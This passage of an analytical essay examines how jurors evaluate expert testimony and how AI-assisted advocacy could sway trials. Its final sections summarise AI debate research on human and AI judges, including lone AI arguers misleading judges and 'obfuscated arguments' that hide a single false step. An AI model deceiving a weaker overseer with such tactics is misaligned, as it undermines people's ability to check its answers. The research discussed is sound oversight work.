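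Anybody can follow the story in Ruth's case, in which a company let poison leak into the ground and a woman who lived beside the factory for eleven years got cancer. Halden's best point, the correction for smoking, describes a population rather than what happened to Ruth. A juror who has settled on the story of the leak may hear the correction as a technicality. Halden's lawyer would do better to offer another story, perhaps one about a heavy smoker looking for somebody to blame. The jurors might then accept the correction because it fitted that story, even if the correction was mistaken.

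A person's motives can also change how others judge the same events. In an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, a driver caused an accident while speeding home. Some participants read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he wanted to hide cocaine. The second group blamed him more for the accident, although its circumstances were identical. An advocate could use this effect without making a false claim about the accident or even arguing about it.

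### What deliberation corrects and what it spreads

Jurors may correct one another's mistakes. Shari Seidman Diamond, a law professor and psychologist, and her colleagues studied the deliberations of 50 real civil juries in Arizona. She reports that jurors considered the content of expert testimony and tried to judge its accuracy. Those who understood it best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. The jurors' written questions to experts were also mostly about substance.

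In the Delaware experiment, deliberation raised the average score from 5.6 to 5.8 out of eight, a small gain but larger than chance would explain. Hans reports that jurors with less formal education, who started with lower scores, gained the most. The transcripts show how deliberation helped. In nearly every jury somebody brought up the half-brother, and usually somebody else explained that he had a different mother. Another juror answered the claim that 57 men could have left the hairs by pointing out that those men weren't all six feet tall and 170 pounds with a scar on their face. He was combining the match with the other evidence, as the odds formula does, but without mathematics.

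Kaye and colleagues report that the defence attorney's fallacy rarely appeared in its pure form in these discussions. Most jurors who mentioned the other possible matches made the better argument that these men left a reasonable doubt. So questionnaires may exaggerate how much the fallacy affects verdicts.

Deliberation also spread a mistake in several juries, when someone repeated the prosecutor's claim that heteroplasmy didn't matter because the defendant didn't have it, and others agreed. One juror used the claim to dismiss the near matches and return to the FBI's figure of 99.98 percent. Jurors could correct the half-brother error because they already knew that half-brothers can have different mothers, but few knew enough about heteroplasmy to question the prosecutor's claim.

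Discussion had a larger effect in one of Schweitzer's experiments. Before deliberating, jurors largely ignored forensic evidence that favoured the defendant. Afterwards, it influenced them nearly as much as the expert's certainty did, presumably because a juror had reminded the others of it. But deliberation did not make jurors care whether anyone had tested the expert's method. Deliberation seems to help when one juror has noticed something the others missed. If an argument is too difficult for all of them, no juror will have anything to point out.

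Jurors in Delaware became more confident that the defendant was the robber as they talked. Their average estimate of the probability rose from 69 to 75 percent, and the median from 80 to 90. The filmed crime had no true culprit, so nobody can say whether talking made their estimates more accurate. By the end, 242 jurors were voting to convict and 216 to acquit, though all had seen the same trial. The researchers had deliberately made the evidence ambiguous, so the nearly even split doesn't prove that jurors were confused, but a more skilful closing argument from either side could have decided many of those verdicts.

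### When judges and juries agree

Some researchers have avoided the weaknesses of simulations by asking judges about real trials. For *The American Jury* (1966), the lawyer Harry Kalven and the sociologist Hans Zeisel had judges record each jury's verdict and the verdict they would have reached themselves. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of both criminal and civil trials, according to the jury researcher Valerie Hans. When they disagreed in a criminal case, it was usually the judge who would have convicted. In civil cases, the disagreements were more evenly balanced between plaintiffs and defendants. Theodore Eisenberg, Valerie Hans and colleagues partly replicated the study in 2005 and again found that juries seem to require more evidence than judges do before convicting. In both studies, judges and juries disagreed mostly when the evidence was ambiguous enough to justify either verdict.

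The 78 percent agreement rate between judges and juries is reassuring about juries if judges are usually right. Suppose that every case has one correct verdict. In the 22 of every 100 trials where judge and jury disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they make at least 22 mistakes in 200 decisions, an average error rate of at least 11 percent. The other 78 trials might contain no mistakes or many, because judge and jury can agree on a wrong verdict. Hans notes that many real cases have no single correct verdict to check against, and that judges rely on many of the same mental shortcuts as other people. Only 7.35 percent of federal judges majored in science or technology in college.

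A stronger argument for juries is that they disagree with judges about as often in complicated trials as in simple ones. If jurors got lost and guessed in complicated trials, they should disagree with judges more often there, and they don't seem to. This is good evidence against jurors being confused when judges are not, but much weaker evidence against errors that both make. A judge and jury who hear the same brilliant but mistaken argument may both believe it, so even very high agreement would not show that judges or juries could resist superhuman advocacy.

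### Whether verdicts follow the evidence

Hans, Diamond and Neil Vidmar are among the leading defenders of the jury. Besides the agreement studies, they can cite the finding that verdicts depend most on the strength of the evidence. However, the main studies measure strength by how strong the judge or the jurors thought the evidence was, which is what advocates try to change. If a lawyer made a weak case look strong to everyone in the courtroom, researchers would record strong evidence and a matching verdict.

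Jurors report that scientific and statistical evidence is among the hardest parts of their task, and the Delaware results suggest that they understand less as the material gets harder. About nine in ten jurors grasped the points that both sides repeated, two-thirds followed the dispute over heteroplasmy, and only half rejected the argument that the DNA match was worthless. *Limited not lazy*, a study of how people evaluate the quality of evidence, warns that jurors' mistakes about expert information can lead to innocent people being convicted.

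Defenders of juries reply that jurors need to understand only enough to decide the case. Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, examined 13 long or technically difficult trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, and judged the verdicts highly or moderately defensible in 11 of them. Jurors in a trade secrets case seemed mystified by the chemistry, but all except one favoured a sensible outcome because the dispute didn't depend on it. How much jurors need to understand varies by case, however, and in Ruth's case, a juror who cannot follow the correction for smoking has missed the main question.

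Lempert blamed most of the trouble in the two weakest verdicts on lawyers and judges. In a lawsuit over contaminated groundwater, the jury asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant and got a confusing answer. The jury's answers on the form then contradicted one another, and the court threw out the verdict. In the other case, several people with asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos, sued for damages. Their expert testified that the disease gets progressively worse, and the jury awarded damages to all of them on the assumption that each would become as ill as the sickest. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence called no witness to explain this. Hans reasonably blames the lawyers for this rather than the jury. But the jurors could not tell from their own knowledge that the expert's account was incomplete, and they depended on the other side's lawyers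 to say so.

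## Credentials, confidence and other cues jurors use

Jurors who cannot check an expert's reasoning still hear where she studied, what she charges and how often she testifies, and they see how she handles hostile questions. Psychologists call these peripheral cues because they can persuade a listener without bearing on whether the argument is sound.

### Two routes to persuasion

Two theories from the 1980s explain when people rely on such cues. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a listener who takes the central route examines an argument and is swayed by its quality, while one who takes the peripheral route uses a shortcut, such as assuming that experts are usually right. People take the central route only if they have both the motive and the ability to examine the argument. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes much the same distinction. According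 to *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), the main difference is that people take one route or the other in Petty and Cacioppo's model but can use both at once in Chaiken's. For example, a juror who understands only half of an epidemiologist's testimony might evaluate that half and accept the rest because the witness is a professor.

In a 1981 experiment, people heard a proposal for compulsory final-year examinations. Some believed it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education and others that it came from a high-school class. Listeners with little personal stake were more persuaded when they thought the proposal came from the commission, whereas listeners with a large stake responded to the quality of the arguments. Jurors presumably want to get the verdict right, so if they rely on such cues, the reason is more likely to be that they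 can't evaluate the arguments. In other experiments, people relied on shortcuts when a message was hard to understand or when they were short of time. People can also treat the number of arguments as a cue, which is one possible reason why the AI persuaders that made the most claims changed listeners' views the most.

### The chemical exposure experiment

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, applied this theory to a trial much like Ruth Dale's. They paid 54 people from around Princeton, New Jersey, to watch a one-hour film of a fictional lawsuit based on real ones. A worker claimed that chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. His employer admitted that he had been exposed, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused the cancer. One expert on each side gave all the evidence on that question.

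The film had four versions, which differed only in the testimony of the worker's expert. In two versions he had degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. In the other two he had degrees from obscure institutions, far fewer publications and a job at a large state university. In one version of each pair he described the animal studies in plain words, such as "liver disease", and in the other he used terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information. In all four versions, the employer's expert had excellent credentials and spoke technically.

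| Worker's expert | Jurors who voted for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong credentials, technical language | 91% | 96% |
| Modest credentials, technical language | 64% | 49% |
| Strong credentials, plain language | 64% | 53% |
| Modest credentials, plain language | 83% | 70% |

Better credentials made the expert far more convincing when the testimony was technical. When it was plain, they did not help, and the expert with weaker credentials did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. Cooper and his co-authors concluded that jurors who could not easily process the evidence judged the expert by his credentials.

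The study is famous but weak evidence. Each version had only 12 to 16 viewers, and the percentages imply that 11 of 12 jurors voted for the worker in the first group and 10 of 16 in the second. The paper reports a probability of 0.001 that chance would produce so large a difference, but the same test run on those counts gives about 0.18. The recalculated result for the combined pattern across all four groups is also weaker than the published one, and is near the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The jurors' estimates of causation are better evidence because the gap between 96 and 49 percent is very large.

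The experiment also doesn't show directly that technical language stopped jurors from following the expert. If it had, the jurors who heard it should have done worse on a test of what he had said, but the average score was 7.27 out of 10 and did not differ reliably between the four groups. The researchers thought the scores were too high to reveal any differences, and jurors can remember testimony without being able to judge it.

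Jurors found the expert with strong credentials more convincing when he used jargon than when he made the same points plainly. The researchers had not predicted this and could not fully explain it. A 1995 press release from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded the Princeton research, had suggested the opposite. According to the release, the legal scholar Joan Hall, a member of the team, found that the most effective expert had strong credentials and used simple language. She may have been drawing on the programme's other studies.

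### Later tests

Larger experiments have found weaker effects of credentials on verdicts. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three mock trials with 1,853 participants in total. Participants read about a highway patrol officer accused of murder. An expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door matched the officer's. The expert had a doctorate in some versions and only a bachelor's degree in others. In all three trials, the doctorate slightly raised ratings of the expert's expertise but had no reliable effect on verdicts.

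This study did not directly replicate the PCB experiment, because Gittings and her co-authors did not vary how technical the testimony was and included no opposing expert. Most participants found the expert's explanation satisfying, so according to the two-route theory they had little need for a shortcut. The results do count against the simpler belief that jurors always defer to a better degree.

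*Influence of expert degree and scientific validity of testimony* (Flick, Smith and Schweitzer, 2022) reports a mock civil trial with 273 participants that varied the expert's degree and the quality of the science. Gittings and colleagues cite it as evidence that jurors value signs of expertise more when the evidence is good. That would fit Chaiken's theory, in which people can weigh the argument and the expert together, better than the idea that jurors rely on credentials only when they can't follow the argument.

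Findings behind the underlying theory have also been hard to replicate. A well-known 1983 study found that people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition, respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. A large replication project failed to reproduce this, but another team then did so with a revised procedure. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tested that procedure on 1,219 people in nine places and found a much smaller effect. In advertising, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues used a replication to question the relevance of Petty and Cacioppo's model in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*. It remains plausible that people use shortcuts when they can't or won't think hard, but courts can't rely on the theory to predict how much a particular cue will sway a particular jury.

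Nearly all these participants decided alone. Salerno and colleagues had 192 students deliberate in 32 juries of six, using a trial adapted from later Princeton materials about PCBs. One expert described a sound study of rats, and the other a flawed study with no control group. The two experts had similar credentials and fees, so jurors could not identify the sounder one from those cues. Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their qualifications, pay and past testimony. Half the juries also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker study, and their members favoured the sounder expert more than the other jurors did.

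Juries were more likely to agree on the verdict that matched the sounder science when the jurors who already favoured it spent more of their comments on the experts' credentials and pay. The researchers suggest that such points are easy to understand and can persuade people who are unmoved by the science. But jurors who favour the wrong expert can use them just as easily. Only 13 of the 32 juries reached a unanimous verdict for the sounder side, and the rest chose the other side or failed to agree within half an hour.

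### Pay, confidence and likeability

In *Hired Gun Effect* (2000), Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus reported three more experiments, which varied what an expert earned for testifying, how often he testified and, in the first experiment, his credentials. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often, apparently regarding them as hired guns. In the third experiment, which compared plain with technical testimony, this effect was most likely when the testimony was technical. A lawyer whose opponent has the more distinguished expert can therefore try to discredit that expert by pointing to his fees. Gittings's first experiment included an expert hired to review the laboratory's report, and jurors treated him no differently from the other experts with doctorates. They weren't told that he was expensive or a regular witness, so being hired may not be enough on its own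 to put jurors off.

Confidence is harder to isolate. In their third experiment, Gittings and her co-authors kept the expert's conclusion and reasons the same but rewrote the testimony to be more casual, hesitant and muddled, with "like" scattered through it. Jurors rated the clearer and more confident expert as more knowledgeable. The rewriting had no detectable overall effect on verdicts, although jurors who rated the expert's knowledge more highly were more likely to convict. Because the rewriting changed clarity and confidence together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

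A confident voice can prompt agreement directly or by influencing what listeners think about the message, according to research described in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024). Some signs of confidence, such as very fast speech, can also make a message hard to understand. In the forensic experiments described earlier, jurors gave far more weight to an expert's certainty than to whether anyone had tested his method.

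The evidence on likeability is clearer. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021), 456 people chose between death and life in prison for a convicted murderer after a psychologist testified that the murderer was likely to be violent again. The likeable version of the psychologist was humble and friendly, while the dislikeable one praised himself, condescended to the lawyers and complained that their questions were repetitive. People found the dislikeable expert less persuasive whether his evidence was good or bad. He was also less persuasive than a neutral expert, so rudeness itself seems to make an expert less persuasive. However, likeability did not necessarily change the sentence people chose.

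Earlier studies did not separate likeability from quality, because their likeable experts often admitted uncertainty, and an expert who admits the limits of an opinion is usually giving a better one. Younan and Martire separated the two by giving participants detailed information about quality. In the good version, the psychologist had interviewed the murderer for 15 hours and independent specialists had checked his opinion. In the bad version, the interview had lasted 30 minutes and a law enforcement official working on the case had checked his opinion. Participants found the better evidence more persuasive, which suggests that cues are less likely to mislead jurors who have good information about an expert's work.

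Jurors have less reason to rely on an expert's gender than on the other cues, and findings on its effect are mixed. The Jury Expert describes an experiment on a price-fixing case that varied the expert's gender and the complexity of the testimony. Gittings and her co-authors report that women in that experiment had less influence than men when the testimony was complex. They also cite a study that found the opposite, and in their own experiments the expert's gender had no consistent effect on verdicts.

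### Which cues are worth trusting

It is reasonable for jurors to consider credentials. They cannot repeat an expert's experiments, so they have to trust somebody, and years of relevant training make an expert more likely to be right. Judges also instruct jurors to consider an expert's qualifications. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* cites a survey in which judges, jurors, lawyers and experts most wanted knowledge and expertise in an expert witness, and closely associated those qualities with educational credentials and reputation.

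Younan and Martire use a list of eight things that logically bear on an expert's opinion. Three concern the opinion: whether the expert states it clearly and admits its limits, what evidence supports it, and whether other suitable experts agree. The others are the validity of the field, the expert's training in that field, training in the specific question, measured accuracy in past cases, and honesty and impartiality. Credentials cover the two kinds of training. Frequent work for one side may bear on impartiality, as may a high fee, though both sides usually pay their experts. Younan and Martire found no evidence that likeable experts give sounder opinions.

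The value of a cue depends on how much more often it accompanies sound opinions than unsound ones. In the same form as the rule for a forensic match,

odds that the opinion is sound after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of sound opinions with the cue ÷ share of unsound opinions with the cue).

Suppose that 80 percent of experts with sound opinions have a doctorate and 40 percent of those with unsound ones do. A doctorate then doubles the odds that an expert's opinion is sound, so a juror who started at 50 percent should move to 67 percent. If likeable experts are equally common in both groups, likeability should not change the juror's estimate.

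Credentials are less informative in litigation than elsewhere because lawyers choose the experts. If 95 of 100 qualified epidemiologists thought the solvent harmless, Ruth's lawyers could still look among the other five for one with an excellent record. The jury would then see two professors who disagree. Jurors would learn much more from knowing whether other qualified experts agree with each professor, but each side has a reason to present its own expert's view as the mainstream one.

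### When polish costs nothing

An expert's fluent, well-referenced report, like a lawyer's polished brief, has been rough evidence of care because it took work to produce. Suppose the 80 and 40 percent in the example above are the shares of careful and careless experts who produce such reports, instead of the shares with doctorates. If AI lets careless experts produce them as often as careful ones, the ratio falls from 2:1 to 1:1, and a clear report is no longer evidence of care. A juror who still treats it as evidence will become 67 percent confident that the expert is careful, when she should have stayed at 50.

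AI editing also removes the warning that bad writing used to give. In the same example, 20 percent of sound reports and 60 percent of unsound ones used to be unclear, so an unclear report should have lowered a juror's estimate that it was sound from 50 to 25 percent. Claude's fluent answer about Prohibition similarly removed the hesitation that would have shown the justices that the point was hopeless.

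None of the courtroom experiments in this section tested testimony written by AI. The researchers wrote or adapted the scripts themselves, so the results show how jurors respond to clarity, jargon and credentials, but we can only infer how AI would use these cues. The nearest direct evidence comes from the online conversations about British policy, in which people could barely tell accurate AI claims from inaccurate ones, but those participants had no expert credentials to weigh.

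Gittings's third experiment gives some reason to doubt that polish alone would decide many cases. More muddled testimony lowered jurors' satisfaction with the explanation only from 6.06 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. AI editing might help more when an expert is incomprehensible or the subject is harder than a DNA match, but nobody has tested either in a courtroom setting.

Cooper's results suggest that better-qualified experts gain from technical language and less qualified ones from plain language. If so, each side's lawyer has a reason to match the difficulty of the testimony to the expert's credentials instead of the jury's needs. An AI system can rewrite a script at any level of difficulty in seconds, and a lawyer could try each version on simulated jurors. Four groups of 12 to 16 people are weak evidence for this strategy, but trying it would take little effort.

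Inexpensive AI coaching will also correct some injustices. If jurors mark down a sound expert because he is clumsy or abrasive, coaching him removes a bias that had nothing to do with his science. Someone in Ruth's position, who can't afford the most practised witnesses, would benefit most. The harm is that the same coaching also removes cues that did carry information.

Some cues remain hard to fake. AI can't give an expert a real doctorate or a record of accurate predictions. A witness who doesn't understand her own report still has to answer questions about it under oath, although rehearsing against a simulated cross-examiner may make her sound as if she does. Jurors may therefore rely more on credentials, which would favour whichever side can pay for the most distinguished expert. Agreement between experts is harder to fake than good prose, but it is weaker evidence if they all relied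 on the same AI system, because they may have copied the same mistake.

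## Whether opposing advocates cancel each other out

In the asbestosis case, the jurors accepted an incomplete account because the defence called no witness to correct it. Defenders of the adversary system can reply that the defence lawyers failed, and that the system works when both sides have able lawyers. If Halden Chemical's expert misuses a statistic, Ruth Dale's lawyers have a strong reason to find the mistake, and the jurors only have to recognise it once the lawyers point it out. On this argument, superhuman advocacy does no harm as long as both sides have it, because each side's AI will expose the other's bad arguments and the tribunal need only decide which side has the better case.

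Some AI safety researchers rely on the same idea when they propose having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) states the assumption behind this proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper compares the proposal with litigation and lists critics' objections to adversarial trials, beginning with the objection that lawyers' skill and tricks influence the outcome.

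### A model of the contest

Suppose that one side in a case deserves to win. A simple model of its chances is

log-odds that the right side wins = evidence as the tribunal perceives it + (skill of the right side's advocate − skill of the wrong side's advocate).

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds of 0 is an even chance, and a log-odds of *x* is a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula:

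| Perceived evidence | Right side's lead in skill | Chance that the right side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% |
| 1 | −2 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | −2 | 18% |

When the advocates are equally skilled, whether both are novices or both are superhuman, their skills cancel and the right side wins 73 percent of the time. With the same evidence, the right side wins only 27 percent of the time when the wrong side's advocate is better by 2, and 95 percent of the time when its own advocate is better by 2. If the better advocate is equally likely to work for either side, the right side wins about 61 percent of cases overall, which is still less than when the advocates are equal.

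Equally skilled advocates can still obscure the evidence. Suppose both sides have systems whose arguments are so hard to follow that the jurors grasp only half of what the evidence shows. The right side then wins only 62 percent of the time, and if the jurors grasped nothing, it would win half the time. Better advocates could also make the evidence clearer. If Ruth's system found the study that counted the same patients twice and showed the jurors the page, the perceived evidence might rise from 1 to 2, and her chance of winning to 88 percent. The cancelling-out argument therefore depends on how unequal the advocates are and whether a strong opponent makes the evidence easier or harder to see, both of which researchers can investigate.

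### How much real lawyers change outcomes

A lawyer's win rate is a poor measure of skill because lawyers and clients choose each other. A fair test would match them at random, and Philadelphia came close to this in murder cases from April 1993. Every fifth defendant too poor to hire a lawyer went to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the results in cases from 1994 to 2005. Their *Measuring the Effect of Defense Counsel on Homicide Case Outcomes* (2012) gives the main sample as 3,412 defendants.

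The public defenders lowered their clients' murder conviction rate by 19 percent, the probability of a life sentence by 62 percent and the expected time in prison by 24 percent. When Anderson and Heaton applied the methods of earlier studies, which had not used random assignment, they found much smaller effects. Earlier researchers who saw little difference between types of defence lawyer may therefore have missed a real one. The article discloses that Anderson worked in a unit of the Defender Association until 2004. Favouritism is unlikely to explain gaps this large, however, because the defenders did not pick their clients.

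Anderson and Heaton point out that under nearly any theory of punishment, the choice of lawyer should make no difference to the outcome. A decision-maker's persuadability is how much their decision changes with the advocate's skill when the case stays the same. In the model, the skill gap implied by a 19 percent reduction in murder convictions depends on the starting conviction rate. If the private lawyers' clients had been convicted of murder half the time, the reduction would bring the rate down to about 40 percent, which corresponds to a skill gap of 0.4. If the rate had been 80 percent, the gap would be about 0.8. Both gaps are well below the illustrative gap of 2, but they are between ordinary human lawyers in the same city.

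The gap had more to do with preparation than with eloquence. The defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and with specialists who gathered evidence for a lighter sentence, and they had their own money for expert witnesses, while the appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for it. In interviews with Anderson and Heaton, judges and lawyers described several features of the system that made appointed lawyers less likely to prepare as thoroughly. AI could narrow such a gap by doing some of an investigator's reading for a lawyer who couldn't afford one. It could also widen the gap if one side's system is much stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to "hinge on access to the most powerful AI systems".

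These figures reflect everything a defence lawyer does, including negotiating pleas, so they don't measure how easily juries are persuaded. Most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas. The defenders' clients in Philadelphia were convicted of as many charges overall as the other defendants, but less often of murder. Defendants pleading guilty to lesser charges could explain that pattern, and so could juries choosing lesser charges. A lawyer's skill in front of a jury can also affect plea bargains, because a prosecutor who expects to lose at trial offers better terms, but the outcomes don't show that effect directly.

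Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, studied the public defender's office in Las Vegas, where felony cases were randomly assigned to lawyers. They found no statistical difference between lawyers by law school or gender, but Hispanic lawyers obtained sentences up to 26 percent shorter on average than Black or white lawyers did. They also found evidence that different approaches to plea bargaining explained part of the variation in sentences.

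In a follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment*, Abrams and Yoon (2008) predicted sentence length from the facts of the case and the defendant. Adding the lawyer's identity doubled the share of the variation they could explain. Lawyers who had been in the office longer did better, which suggests that at least part of the skill comes from practice. An AI system that could give beginners that skill would make lawyers more equal, but much of the benefit would come in negotiations that no tribunal hears.

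### Cross-examination and opposing experts

At trial, a lawyer can challenge the other side's expert by cross-examining them or by calling a second expert. *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court's leading decision on when judges should admit scientific testimony, relied on both methods to protect jurors from weak science. Neither has worked well in mock trials. The psychologist Margaret Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence*, on her website, that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in an expert's methods.

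Cross-examination did help the jurors in Salerno's PCB trial, where it exposed the flaws in the weaker study. It may work when the questions identify the flaw plainly enough, but a lawyer has to see the flaw first.

Many lawyers may not notice flaws in an opponent's scientific evidence. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes a survey in which lawyers evaluated summaries of research that an expert might present. They rated the evidence more highly when the field generally accepted it, whether or not the study was valid. Asked what they would do as opposing counsel, 95 percent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and most described this as routine. If lawyers object to everything, their objections don't help the tribunal tell which testimony deserves one. AI could help by reading the methods section of every study and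 alerting a lawyer when one had no control group.

An opposing expert doesn't depend on the lawyer's grasp of science, and Kovera reports that experts do identify the flaws when asked to testify against a badly designed study. But in experiments by Lora Levett and Kovera, hearing an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general without making them better at telling good research from bad. In one experiment, jurors who heard an opposing expert convicted more often, whether or not that expert had addressed the methods behind the original testimony.

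Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, concluded that the opposing expert safeguard "in its current form" is ineffective. In a simulated murder trial, she also tested several changes designed to reduce the influence of jurors' attitudes and experts' credentials, which she thought had potential but needed more research. In experiments on eyewitness evidence, however, opposing experts made jurors more sceptical and more attentive to the conditions in which the witness had seen the crime.

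General distrust shrinks the perceived evidence in the model. Jurors who learn that the epidemiologists contradict each other, and conclude that epidemiology can prove anything, have moved from 1 towards 0. The two experts' arguments cancel out, but the jurors also discount the evidence itself. The students who gave a blood match no weight after reading a bad argument for it reacted similarly. If AI systems supply each side with a fluent, well-referenced attack on every study in the case, jurors will have even more reason to distrust all the studies equally.

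### Two arguers and a less informed judge

Researchers working on AI supervision have run experiments that can show whether argument leads people to the truth, which mock trials with no correct verdict cannot. In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers to a question, one of which is correct. Either two arguers defend one answer each, or a single arguer defends an answer that is wrong half the time. The arguers know the relevant facts and the judge doesn't.

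Michael and colleagues asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories that only the arguers could read. The arguers were human, most of them from New York University's debating team, and could support their claims with short quotations that software verified. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after hearing both sides and 74 percent after hearing one. When both sides argued, judges reached their verdicts after seeing an average of only 3.5 percent of the story. Lone arguers defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

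The researchers then had GPT-4 argue instead, and adding a second side made no difference. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges often caught it. It also seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments, so it had little chance to expose flaws in them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story with a stronger arguer. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote sixteen versions of its argument, and software chose the most persuasive. Human judges answered 60 percent of the questions correctly without help, 78 percent after hearing one side and 88 percent after hearing both. Letting the judges question the two arguers did not improve their accuracy, which suggests that allowing jurors to ask more questions might help less than expected.

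Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguers were and rated them with the formula used to rank chess players, which has the same form as the model above. Each AI system received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings measures the advantage of being right, which corresponds to perceived evidence in the model, and it grew as the systems became more persuasive. Judges who heard two strong arguers chose the truth more often than judges who heard two weak ones, while a stronger lone arguer misled them more often. This is the best evidence that skilled opponents do more than cancel each other out, but the judges in this part of the study were AI models, not people.

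Unlike judges of fictional stories, the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had prior opinions on the subject. GPT-4o argued about factual claims on COVID-19 to 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent when two copies of the system argued opposing sides, though three in ten final judgments were still wrong. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent when only one copy argued. The single copy did the most harm when it defended the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, about half of whom changed their minds.

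The most recent experiment, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger arguer, Claude Opus 4.5. The model argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they heard both sides, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after they heard only one.

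The improvement is less impressive than it looks. People who guessed would be right half the time, so judges who started at 41 percent could have gained nearly nine points by becoming confused. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right at the end, and 92 people tossing coins would end up at least that far from half roughly one time in six. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists verify them. Even so, the gap between hearing one side and hearing both is strikingly similar in most of the experiments:

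| Experiment | Arguers | Judges right after one side | Judges right after both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly student debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers have criticised the comparison with a lone arguer. An ordinary adviser is presumably right more than half the time, so the comparison makes a second arguer look more useful than it would be in everyday life. The criticism applies less to trials, where a lone advocate would be one of the parties.

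Jurors also decide in groups, and Carro's team tested the effect of group discussion. People who read a debate and then discussed it in small groups were right 63 percent of the time before the discussion and 62 percent after it. Combining judges' separate answers in a vote, with more weight for the confident ones, gave the best result, 65 percent. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, but about a quarter of the judgments made with at least 75 percent confidence were wrong.

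### When an able opponent is not enough

Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on the certified quotations. Without them, an arguer with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell. Exhibits and transcripts do a similar job in court, where they let a juror confirm that a study contains the sentence a lawyer has read out. But no quotation from the study would settle whether Ruth's expert corrected properly for smoking.

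Judges also have to use the opponent's criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concerns AI judges, and its companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, suggests asking two questions before relying on a debate: whether the critic is really better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and whether the judge uses the criticism to verify the answer or treats it "as testimony". A juror who believes a criticism because the critic sounds expert is relying on cues again, and if a second critic who sounds just as expert disagrees, she will be no better able to decide than she was before hearing either of them.

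A widening gap in ability between the advocates and the judge is also a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites experiments with four games that compared several ways for a weaker AI system to supervise a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often, but every method worked less well as the stronger system improved. This trend is compatible with Khan's result, because there the arguers improved while the judge could still easily settle the question with a quotation.

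In Michael's experiments, both the arguers and the judges made mistakes. In 46 percent of the wrong judgments after two-sided debates, the honest arguer had left out important evidence that a better advocate might have used. In 38 percent, the honest arguer had made the point clearly and the judge had missed it. In a quarter, the judge had stopped the debate after one round, before either side could rebut the other. (A wrong judgment could have several causes.) Better advocates on both sides would prevent only some of these errors. A jury cannot stop a trial early, but it can still lose track of the arguments when both sides argue well.

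The most serious difficulty appeared in experiments with human debaters that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran at OpenAI around 2020, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions. Michael and colleagues describe the problem, which Barnes and Christiano called "obfuscated arguments". The dishonest debater built a long argument of many small steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence which step was wrong. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and exactly one is faulty. If the honest advocate can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, a juror who checks one step at random has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and will then see the honest advocate as evasive and the dishonest one as thorough.

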